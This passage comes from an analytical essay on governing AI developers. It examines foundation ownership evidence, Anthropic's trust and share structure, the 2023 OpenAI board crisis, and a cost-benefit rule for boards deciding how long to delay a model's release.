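Hansmann and Thomsen also compared foundation-owned companies with each other. They took 110 of the larger ones, in each of which the foundation held more than half the votes, and followed them from 2003 to 2008. Each company got one point for each of these features:

- No more than two people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's.
- Private outside investors own part of the company.
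- Part of the company trades on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation has its own office at a different address.
- The foundation's charter gives it a general charitable purpose.

A company couldn't score for both private investors and listed shares, so the maximum score was five. The idea was that a foundation board at some distance from the company would judge the company as an owner does, instead of defending the board's own decisions.

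They then estimated how profit before interest and tax, as a percentage of the company's assets, varied with the score:

return on assets = 1.1 × score + effects of size, age, industry and year

So a company that scored 4 earned about 3.3 percentage points more than an otherwise similar company that scored 1. That is a big difference when the average return was 5%.

In the simpler comparisons too, companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned more (6.4%) than the rest (3.8%). Companies that shared some directors, but no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, did best, ahead of those that shared none. One or two shared directors can presumably keep the others informed without outvoting them. By this standard, OpenAI's heavily overlapping foundation and company boards are a poor choice.

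Good results might produce high scores, since profitable companies may find it easier to sell shares, attract outside directors and pay for a second office. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 of the companies. Those scores predicted profits from 2003 to 2008 about as well as the later scores did, while high profits in 1998 did not lead to higher scores later. They also argue that many of these arrangements came about almost by accident, depending on who was in the founder's family and circle of friends.

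This is decent evidence that the structure affects results, but it is much weaker than evidence from an experiment. Hansmann and Thomsen say the raw differences look too large to be purely cause and effect. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the relationship shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though scores changed too little in five years for this test to be very informative. They also couldn't show which features mattered, and moving a foundation into a new office probably won't raise profits.

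The most awkward evidence comes from banks, which the main sample left out. From 1988, Danish law let savings associations become companies controlled by foundations. Only 6 of the 17 that converted survived to 2009. Some took excessive risks and failed in the financial crisis, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for not monitoring them properly. The law had required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well, so they were largely monitoring themselves. Parliament dropped that rule in 2011.

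Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that the banks also lacked an admired founder. Directors of the successful foundations often say their job is to carry on what the founder built, and this sense of duty may motivate them as shares and bonuses motivate directors elsewhere. If that's right, the Danish results are only partly reassuring about AI. Those directors inherited an instruction to keep a good company going, and they can judge fairly well from its profits whether they are succeeding. The directors of an AI charity may have to damage a successful company for the sake of its purpose, with no comparable measure for deciding when. Directors who identify strongly with the company's success might be especially reluctant to do so. Most of the Danish founders are also long dead, whereas an AI board may have to restrain a founder who is alive, famous and running the company.

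Banks are arguably a closer match for AI developers than breweries are, because banks and AI developers can both take risks that look profitable for years and then hurt a great many people at once.

### Novo Nordisk's board in 2025

A dispute in Denmark in 2025 showed how forcefully a self-perpetuating board can act. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra voting rights. Novo Nordisk had become Europe's most valuable company by selling the weight-loss drug Wegovy and the diabetes drug Ozempic. It then lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly, and by the autumn of 2025 its shares had fallen by well over half from their 2024 peak.

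The company replaced its chief executive that summer. The Foundation also wanted to replace most of the board, while the board preferred a gradual renewal that kept some experienced directors. In October the two sides announced that they couldn't agree, and seven of the board's twelve members said they would leave: the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors. At a special meeting in November, the Foundation used its votes to install new directors, with its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chair of the company's board. Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016 and thought the old board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market.

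A foundation removed most of a large company's board within weeks, even though nobody can vote out the foundation's own directors. Scattered shareholders would probably have needed a long and expensive campaign to do the same. This suggests that ownerless boards are not always passive.

The episode is less comforting about accountability. Investors who owned nearly three-quarters of the company could not have stopped the change, though some of the large ones objected. If Sørensen turns out to be wrong, only his colleagues on the Foundation's board can act. Sharing a chair also weakens the separation between the two boards, which was associated with good results in the Danish data, even though only a few people sit on both. Danish law has banned a shared chair for savings banks since 2011.

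The Foundation also acted for ordinary business reasons, after an obvious fall in the share price. Nobody yet knows whether a foundation would act as quickly against a company that was thriving and becoming dangerous.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is a company with shareholders, but in practice they have very little say. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its proposed sale of shares to the public, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". Under that structure, control rests mainly with two special shares, and neither entitles its holder to any profit.

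The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one class of Anthropic's shares, which elects and removes a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders have one vote per share, but together they can never have more than 49.9% of the votes on those matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

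The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that another holding of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. By that ratio, the founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the purpose of the supervoting power was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

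If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes generally follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This slows a takeover, though even a successful bidder could win only the minority of seats that the trust doesn't fill.

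Share classes that leave control with a few people are now common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged them by 2.4 points. The gap makes it hard to argue that limiting shareholders' control ruins a company, but it doesn't prove that doing so helps, because investors probably let the most promising founders keep control.

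### Who chooses the trustees?

The trust has five seats, and the trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms, so Anthropic too has a self-perpetuating board at the top. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which the trustees manage for a purpose rather than for particular people. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are meant to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

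Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs Anthropic's trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty in late October 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left that seat in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper. But trustees who might later want a well-paid job at the company have a reason not to annoy its executives. A ban on taking such jobs for a few years after leaving the trust would be an easy fix.

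Trustees choose directors and give advice, but Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. The trust gets advance notice of some major steps, which loops writes include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trustees could then ask the directors they appointed to stop the transfer, or replace those directors.

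The trust's right to appoint a majority of the directors doesn't guarantee that it controls the board. Jay Kreps, one of its appointees, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees still hadn't filled his seat in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three others, so the trust had no majority, and the rules then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Even with all seven seats full, the three directors whom the founders elect need to persuade only one of the trust's four to win a vote.

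The trust's powers have no expiry date, but shareholders can change them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic said it included the failsafe because the trust was an experiment and might turn out badly. The weakness is that shareholders would be most likely to use the failsafe when the trust was costing them money.

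According to loops, the company's certificate of incorporation allows the trust's special stock to be turned into ordinary shares only if the trust agrees, along with large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The failsafe is instead in the separate trust agreement, which was still secret when loops wrote on 7 October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, made the same complaint about undisclosed rules two weeks later, just before the filing.

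Mowshowitz reads the structure in the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from a class of stock that can vote only on certain limited matters. The trust can therefore restrain the founders only as long as the founders and employees don't unite against it. They would be most likely to unite if the trustees tried to hold back the company or replace a popular chief executive.

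KSL reports that if somebody with no commitment to the mission got hold of the trust's stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose. Under those provisions, directors have to balance several interests, so a new board could change the company's direction a great deal and still comply.

### Answering to investors or to the public

Critics who want Anthropic's shareholders to have more power are right that somebody should be able to remove a bad board. The objection to giving shareholders that power is that they would also use it against good boards. If directors held back a lucrative model for six months because of a danger that never appeared, investors would see only the lost revenue. A board afraid of losing the next election might therefore release the model early.

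Shareholders don't all want the same thing, though. Suppose a pension fund has 2% of its money in an AI developer and 98% in the rest of the economy. A hasty release raises the developer's value by 10% but causes cyberattacks that cut the value of everything else by 1%. The fund gains 0.2% of its total money on the developer and loses 0.98% on everything else, so it should vote against the release. On purely financial grounds, a founder or employee with nearly everything in the developer should vote for it. Engine No. 1's victory at ExxonMobil, where it argued that the company was badly prepared for a shift away from oil, suggests that large investors will sometimes act on a broader concern when it also looks like good business.

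Depending on this would be risky. The fund has to foresee the damage, and it may assume that a competitor would release a similar model anyway. Shareholders rarely get to vote on a single product. The fund's calculation also leaves out harm to people who own no shares or have not yet been born.

Trustees and foundation directors can take those people into account, but the public didn't choose them and can't dismiss them. A developer could partly address this problem by giving some seats on its highest board to outside bodies, as Carlsberg's foundation does. It would make sense to use several, such as a scientific academy, a consumer group and a university, so that no single one is worth capturing. Those directors would still have to learn the business from its executives, but they would not owe their seats to the executives or to each other.

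## Giving the board power to dismiss the chief executive

Directors who are independent of the executives may still be unable to remove one. OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Four days later it agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

### The directors and their majority

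The board had six members that autumn. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University policy centre. When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it said that the nonprofit was the governing body for all OpenAI activities and that the independent directors held no equity. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no vote on who ran the company.

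Sutskever and the three outsiders held four of the board's six votes, a thin and recent majority. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three departures from the board that year gave him the chance.

### Four days in November

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed the dismissal and told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over the next day. According to GeekWire, she phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon on Friday. The board immediately posted an announcement online saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Altman testified that the directors refused to tell him anything more. According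 to Lopatto (2026), he warned them that a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop it. By that night Brockman, who had lost his board seat, had resigned, along with several researchers.

The directors spent the weekend talking with Altman about his possible return, while Microsoft set up a subsidiary that could employ him and anyone who came with him. The talks had failed by Sunday night, and the board replaced Murati, who now wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

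On Monday employees threatened in a letter to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. More than 750 people, out of a staff of about 770, signed within days, according to Field (2026) in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

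The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' profit units at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The sale looked unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Microsoft's offer gave some protection to employees who left. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft put the cost of taking on the team, including its unvested stakes, at about $25 billion. That averages about $32 million per employee, though the stakes were very unequal.

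On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives texted about who should sit on a new board. They considered 14 people and the Microsoft group vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, though Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions. That night OpenAI announced a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. He still faced an internal investigation, Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

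### What the directors had against him

The directors said very little in public at the time. On the Sunday they added that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The details came out mainly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a deposition quoted by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, McCauley agreed that six complaints had contributed to the decision. They were that Altman had:

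- dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- misinformed directors that a safety board, which reviewed new releases, had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model
- failed to disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that safety board's review
- failed to tell directors about ChatGPT before its release
- falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board
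- falsely claimed that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review.

Toner also objected in her testimony that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund while the board counted him as a director with no financial interest in the company. She testified that in April 2023 he proposed removing D'Angelo over a conflict of interest that the board had already decided to allow. She suspected that the conflict was an excuse, and that Altman wanted D'Angelo removed because D'Angelo had begun to take his duties more seriously.

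At the trial in May 2026, Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports. He had described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology. He said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but accepted that he probably never emailed the directors about ChatGPT's release.

Much of the directors' evidence came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for them. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes the memo's central charge, a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever admitted he had believed what she told him without checking it with the other people involved, including the lawyer whose opinion on GPT-4 Turbo was in dispute.

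The lawsuit probably changed the public account of Murati's role more than any other part of the story. Isaac (2024) had reported that she took concerns to the board in the weeks before the dismissal. The depositions established that she had supplied much of the case against Altman and was then the first to sign the staff's demand for his return.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but kept the full report private. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. It also found that the directors had moved too fast to hold a full inquiry, had given key partners no notice and had not let Altman respond. They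 had not expected the company to fall into crisis.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A chief executive's conduct rarely obliges a board to dismiss them, so this conclusion leaves open whether dismissing him was reasonable.

The summary also states that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. Fortune (2023) reported that Shear had written much the same on the weekend he took over. Yet four of McCauley's six points concern safety reviews or safety expertise. Both accounts can be true if the directors thought Altman had misled them about safety checks but did not think any particular product was dangerous. Still, someone who read only the summary would not learn that safety checks were a factor.

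The two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, but Sutskever testified that he had no reason to question either man's independence. Publishing the full report, with witnesses' names removed, would have let people outside OpenAI judge for themselves.

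### Did the directors simply handle it badly?

The directors certainly made avoidable mistakes. Sutskever told the court that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice, and Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city". The directors also misjudged Murati. She had complained about Altman at length, once in a document she shared with him, but she testified that her concerns were entirely about management, and such complaints didn't necessarily mean she wanted him dismissed. Toner recalled that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would help decide the outcome.

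Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. But Altman and Microsoft needed only a weekend to organise a response, so secrecy helped the directors very little, and it lost them the trust of people they needed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Murati wanted Altman back partly because, in her words, the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". If she and Sutskever had both defended the decision to the staff on Friday afternoon, the letter would not have had its two most persuasive signatures.

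### Was the legal power worth anything?

Even a well-run dismissal would have been risky, because the staff could continue their work elsewhere. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees joining a competitor. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing, and Musk's lawyers state in a filing quoted by Heath that Microsoft had rights to all of OpenAI's technology short of AGI. Musk alleges in his complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon, that Microsoft had so far paid only a fraction of its $13 billion. At the time, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, thought a move to Microsoft might set the team back as little as four to six months.

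According to Sutskever, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting it happen could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, since the charity exists to benefit humanity and not to preserve itself. But closing OpenAI would have made the world safer only if the work had stopped or moved to a more careful organization. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff meant that the same people would probably have resumed the work within months, under a board elected by ordinary shareholders.

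Still, the directors' legal power gave them some leverage. Nobody could remove them, so Altman and Microsoft had to bargain for their resignations. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first. Altman also accepted an investigation and Summers as a director, although Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let Summers decide Altman's future.

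### Was the reversal a fair check on the board?

The four directors answered to no shareholders, members or voters, and they would not explain a decision that put about 770 people's jobs at risk. The staff could block the decision only by threatening to resign. Nearly all of them made that threat, including Murati and Sutskever, who knew the evidence best.

However, most of the people who signed had never seen that evidence, so they could judge how the board had behaved towards them but not whether Altman had misled it. They also had a strong financial reason to want him back. Sutskever, whose vested stake was worth about $4 billion, testified that he wasn't worried about losing it and had changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Even if that is true, he was judging the consequences of the dismissal, not the grounds for it. The same pressure would have worked against a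 board that was right about its chief executive, and the public, which the charity exists to benefit, had no say.

The reversal doesn't seem to have made OpenAI more accountable for safety either. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and accused management of withholding resources it had promised. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team.

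The directors probably lost so quickly because they handled the dismissal badly, and they couldn't recover from their mistakes because they depended on the staff and Microsoft. The argument that the reversal was a fair check on the board is much weaker, although the staff were right that the board owed them an explanation.

### How Uber's investors removed a founder

In 2017 some investors in Uber, the ride-hailing company, got its chief executive to resign, although their legal position was weaker than that of OpenAI's board. A former engineer had described sexual harassment at the company that February, and Uber's board hired the former US attorney general Eric Holder and his law firm to investigate. In June the board adopted the firm's recommendations, and Travis Kalanick, the chief executive and co-founder, went on leave. A week later five large investors, including the venture capital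 firm Benchmark, sent him a letter demanding that he resign. They held about 40% of the votes. Kalanick and his allies held more, so the investors could not vote him out, but he resigned within hours.

Kalanick knew that Uber was losing billions of dollars and would need more money from investors like these. They could also take him to court. Benchmark sued him for fraud that August to try to take away board seats he controlled. It dropped the case after SoftBank bought a large stake in Uber the following January. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition to bring Kalanick back, but Uber had well over 10,000, and no major investor was offering to hire them all.

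OpenAI's directors could vote Altman out, a power Uber's investors didn't have over Kalanick, but the directors had no other leverage. They weren't funding the company, so they had no money to withhold, and its biggest investor sided with Altman. The three outside directors held no stake in the company. Sutskever was the only one who could tell the staff that he stood to lose alongside them, and he changed sides within three days. Uber's investors also had much less to explain, because they acted after a public scandal and a formal inquiry.

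An AI developer cannot count on its investors to force out a chief executive as Uber's did. Uber's investors wanted Kalanick out because he was costing them money. If he had been reckless and very profitable, they would have had less reason to act, and that is when an AI developer most needs a board willing to dismiss its chief executive.

### What a board can arrange beforehand

Directors need information that does not pass through the chief executive. OpenAI's rules could have required written notice of every major release, sent the safety board's minutes straight to the directors, and let them question any employee without permission. In 2023 the directors could then have asked the legal department whether it had exempted GPT-4 Turbo. They might have responded to one provable complaint in the spring with a formal warning, instead of dismissing Altman in November over a pattern they had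 mostly learned about second-hand. In March 2024 OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff. Both should help, though the hotline depends on staff using it.

The board also needs its own lawyers, who should have no ties to management and have experience of removing chief executives. The old directors had legal advice, but by Sutskever's account it was poor. Better lawyers would probably have told them to put Altman on leave, give him the complaints and hear his answers. WilmerHale's inquiry took three months, but one limited to three or four incidents might have taken a few weeks. News of the inquiry might have leaked, but a board that is still investigating a chief executive can reinstate him without having to resign. Good lawyers would also have helped the directors to stand firm. In December 2023, Toner said the company had used an "intimidation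 tactic" to try to make her restore Altman (Fortune, 2023).

A successor should know the reasons for the dismissal and agree in advance to defend them. Murati had one night to prepare, and OpenAI had three chief executives between Friday and Sunday. The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner called it "an option worth considering", according to Lopatto (2026), but the talks ended almost at once. The staff's letter objected to the second change of leader that weekend, which the board would not have needed with a committed successor. Sounding out an executive may alert the chief executive, so an outside director with management experience might be a safer standby. If the board renews the arrangement every year, the renewal won't suggest that it is planning a dismissal.

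Directors should prepare an explanation for staff before they dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI held an all-staff meeting two hours after dismissing Altman. The directors could have used it to describe his ownership of the start-up fund and the release of ChatGPT, since staff could check both and neither would have exposed Murati or Sutskever as a source. They also needed to tell staff what would happen to the share sale. They couldn't force the buyers to go ahead, but they could have promised to seek a sale on similar terms. Some of the 770 staff would have left anyway, but the board only needed to persuade enough senior researchers and engineers to keep the company working.

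Of these safeguards, having several sources of money and computing would have made the most difference in 2023, but it is also the hardest to arrange. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's cash and computers and had rights to its models, so the staff could have moved there and continued their work almost as before. If OpenAI had divided these roles among several partners, rivals would still have tried to hire its researchers, as Salesforce did that week by publicly offering to match their pay. But 750 people could not easily have moved together to a company without the models or enough spare chips. OpenAI now buys computing from several suppliers, including Oracle and Amazon. But its employees' shares are worth far more than in 2023, so they would have even more to lose from a dismissal that frightened investors.

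## Deciding how far the board may delay a model

A board that would struggle to dismiss its chief executive may still be able to delay a new model, because delay is a smaller step and doesn't require directors to accuse anyone. But directors need some idea of how long a delay is worthwhile, and their own incentives may lead them to choose one that is too long or too short.

### Who gains and who gets the blame

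The directors of a pure nonprofit gain nothing personally from a model's benefits, since they own no shares and hardly anyone thanks a board for a cure that arrived six months sooner. But if the model helps someone attack a power grid, reporters and prosecutors will ask why the board approved it. Economists have long made a similar complaint about drug regulators, who face public anger when they approve a harmful drug but hear little about the people who died waiting for a good one. A nonprofit board could therefore delay useful technology for months while sincerely believing it was being responsible.

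In practice, the pressure towards caution may be weak. Directors get most of their information from executives who usually want to release the model. And the OpenAI Foundation, as a large shareholder, loses money when a delay lowers the share price.

Directors who answer to investors have the opposite problem, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company is worth $850 billion, and its new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. A delay that removed the danger would cost $1.2 billion in profit. The public should want the delay, since the expected damage is $5 billion. But the shareholders' expected loss from a disaster is at most $850 million, so on financial grounds they should prefer to release the model. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Elon Musk conceded part of this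 at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, testifying that the for-profit form "creates some safety risk" and that his own for-profit company, xAI, has the same problem.

### A break-even rule

Directors of either kind can check their instincts against a simple rule. Delay pays if

fall in probability of harm × size of harm > monthly benefit × months of delay × share of the benefit that rivals would not supply

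Suppose a new model would bring the public $2 billion of benefit a month, and the board is considering three more months of safety tests. Rivals sell models nearly as good, so users could get 80% of the benefit elsewhere. The harm that the directors fear would cost $1 trillion. The delay then costs the public

$2 billion × 3 × 0.2 = $1.2 billion,

which is 0.12% of $1 trillion. The delay pays if the tests reduce the probability of harm by more than 0.12 percentage points. A fall from 0.5% to 0.3% would be enough.

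| Share rivals would not supply | Cost of a three-month delay | Fall in probability that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.3 billion | 0.03 points |
| 20% | $1.2 billion | 0.12 points |
| 50% | $3 billion | 0.3 points |
| 100% | $6 billion | 0.6 points |

Under this rule, a developer with close rivals can justify waiting for quite small gains in safety, while one that is far ahead needs a better reason to wait.

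The most important thing the rule leaves out is that a rival's model can cause the harm as well as provide the benefit. Suppose the tests would reduce the risk from the developer's own model by 0.3 points, but during the delay customers move to a less careful rival whose model adds 0.25 points of risk. The net reduction is only 0.05 points, which is no longer enough to justify the delay. The rival may also keep the lead, along with the customers, researchers and investors that come with it, and then make the decisions about the next, more dangerous model. So the rule should use the probability that anyone's model causes the harm, which is much harder to estimate.

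The directors can't measure even their own model's risk to a tenth of a percentage point. Lopatto reports that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told the court that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". Some faults also appear only when millions of people use a model, so a delay can postpone the discovery of problems as well as their consequences. However, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) anyone can download. OpenAI gave this reason in July 2025 for indefinitely delaying its first open-weight language model in years, though the delay lasted only about three weeks. Its head of research for the project said such a model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

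The rule is still useful because it makes directors identify which number they disagree about. A founder who fears that the board will be too cautious could let its safety committee hold a model for 30 days on suspicion alone, but require the full board to estimate each term in writing before extending the delay. The board would then find it harder to delay a model out of vague unease, or to release one merely because nobody had proved it dangerous.

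### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The result also depends heavily on how large the harm could be. If each life counts as $10 million, a round figure below the one American transport regulators use, human extinction would be a harm of about $80,000 trillion. The three-month delay would then be worth its cost if it reduced the risk of extinction by one in 67 million. Valuing the harm this way would seem to justify almost any delay, unless the benefits of advanced AI are enormous too.

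The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* compares the loss from delay with the loss from extinction. It considers how many people could live if humanity settled the galaxies around our own. Even on a conservative estimate, every second of delay loses the chance of about 100 trillion lives. Bostrom still favored caution over haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years loses less than 1% of the total, while extinction loses all of it. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a three-month delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by one in four billion.

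Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive, and gets a very different answer. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

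(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows a choice of launch date, he usually finds that it is best to wait a while, though rarely for more than a few years. The best delay is short if safety research is progressing rapidly, because the risk soon falls, or if it is barely progressing, because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense when progress is somewhere in between. In many versions of the model, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full use, since researchers learn the most once they have the real system to study.

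So the paper supports a board's power to delay more than its 97% figure suggests. A safety committee that holds a finished model while researchers study it is doing roughly what Bostrom recommends. His question about the speed of safety progress is also a good one for directors to ask, whatever they think of his other numbers.

Bostrom's model probably exaggerates the harm of a short pause. In it, everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so about 0.6% of people would lose their chance of a much longer life during a three-month pause. But by his own figure, 170,000 people die each day, which is about one in 130 of the world's population each year. At that rate, about 0.2% of people would lose that chance. A three-month pause would then be worth it for people now alive if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.2 percentage points.

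A more basic objection is that the paper counts only existing people. Bostrom acknowledges this, and in a forum post introducing the paper he warned that other factors matter to an overall judgement. But most parents would object strongly to a gamble that lengthened their own lives on average at a high risk of leaving humanity with no future. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another question is who is entitled to take the gamble. Bostrom accepts that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy ones, yet at present a few executives and directors would choose for all of them. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even bigger risks than would be rational for humanity, which is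 a reason not to leave the decision to people who simply want to live to see the results.

### Models that developers have held back

OpenAI's best-known delay came when it was still a pure nonprofit. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a version less than a tenth of the full size because it feared that people would use the larger one for spam and fake news. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built a copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing and published it for anyone to download, so continuing to withhold the original achieved very little.

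OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without its outside directors' knowledge, so they had no chance to delay it. Lopatto reports that Toner testified she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". The directors might well have approved the release, since the underlying technology was already on sale to software developers.

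Anthropic, a company with shareholders, had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT before ChatGPT came out. It says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its leaders worried about setting off a race to build more powerful systems. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then, OpenAI's ChatGPT had started that race anyway and become the famous product. Anthropic's decision was admirable, but because it waited alone, it probably postponed the race by a few months at most.

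Since then OpenAI has set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) within the nonprofit's board, and the committee can halt a release. Fortune (2025) describes it as a four-person panel led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, whose concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. Kolter testified at the 2026 trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

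Two delays in the about year and a half since Kolter became chair suggest that the committee does more than approve whatever management sends it. They don't show that it is strict enough, because OpenAI released well over a dozen models in that time, and a delay might last two days or two months. OpenAI could settle this question by publishing how long each delay lasted and the reason for it after releasing the model.

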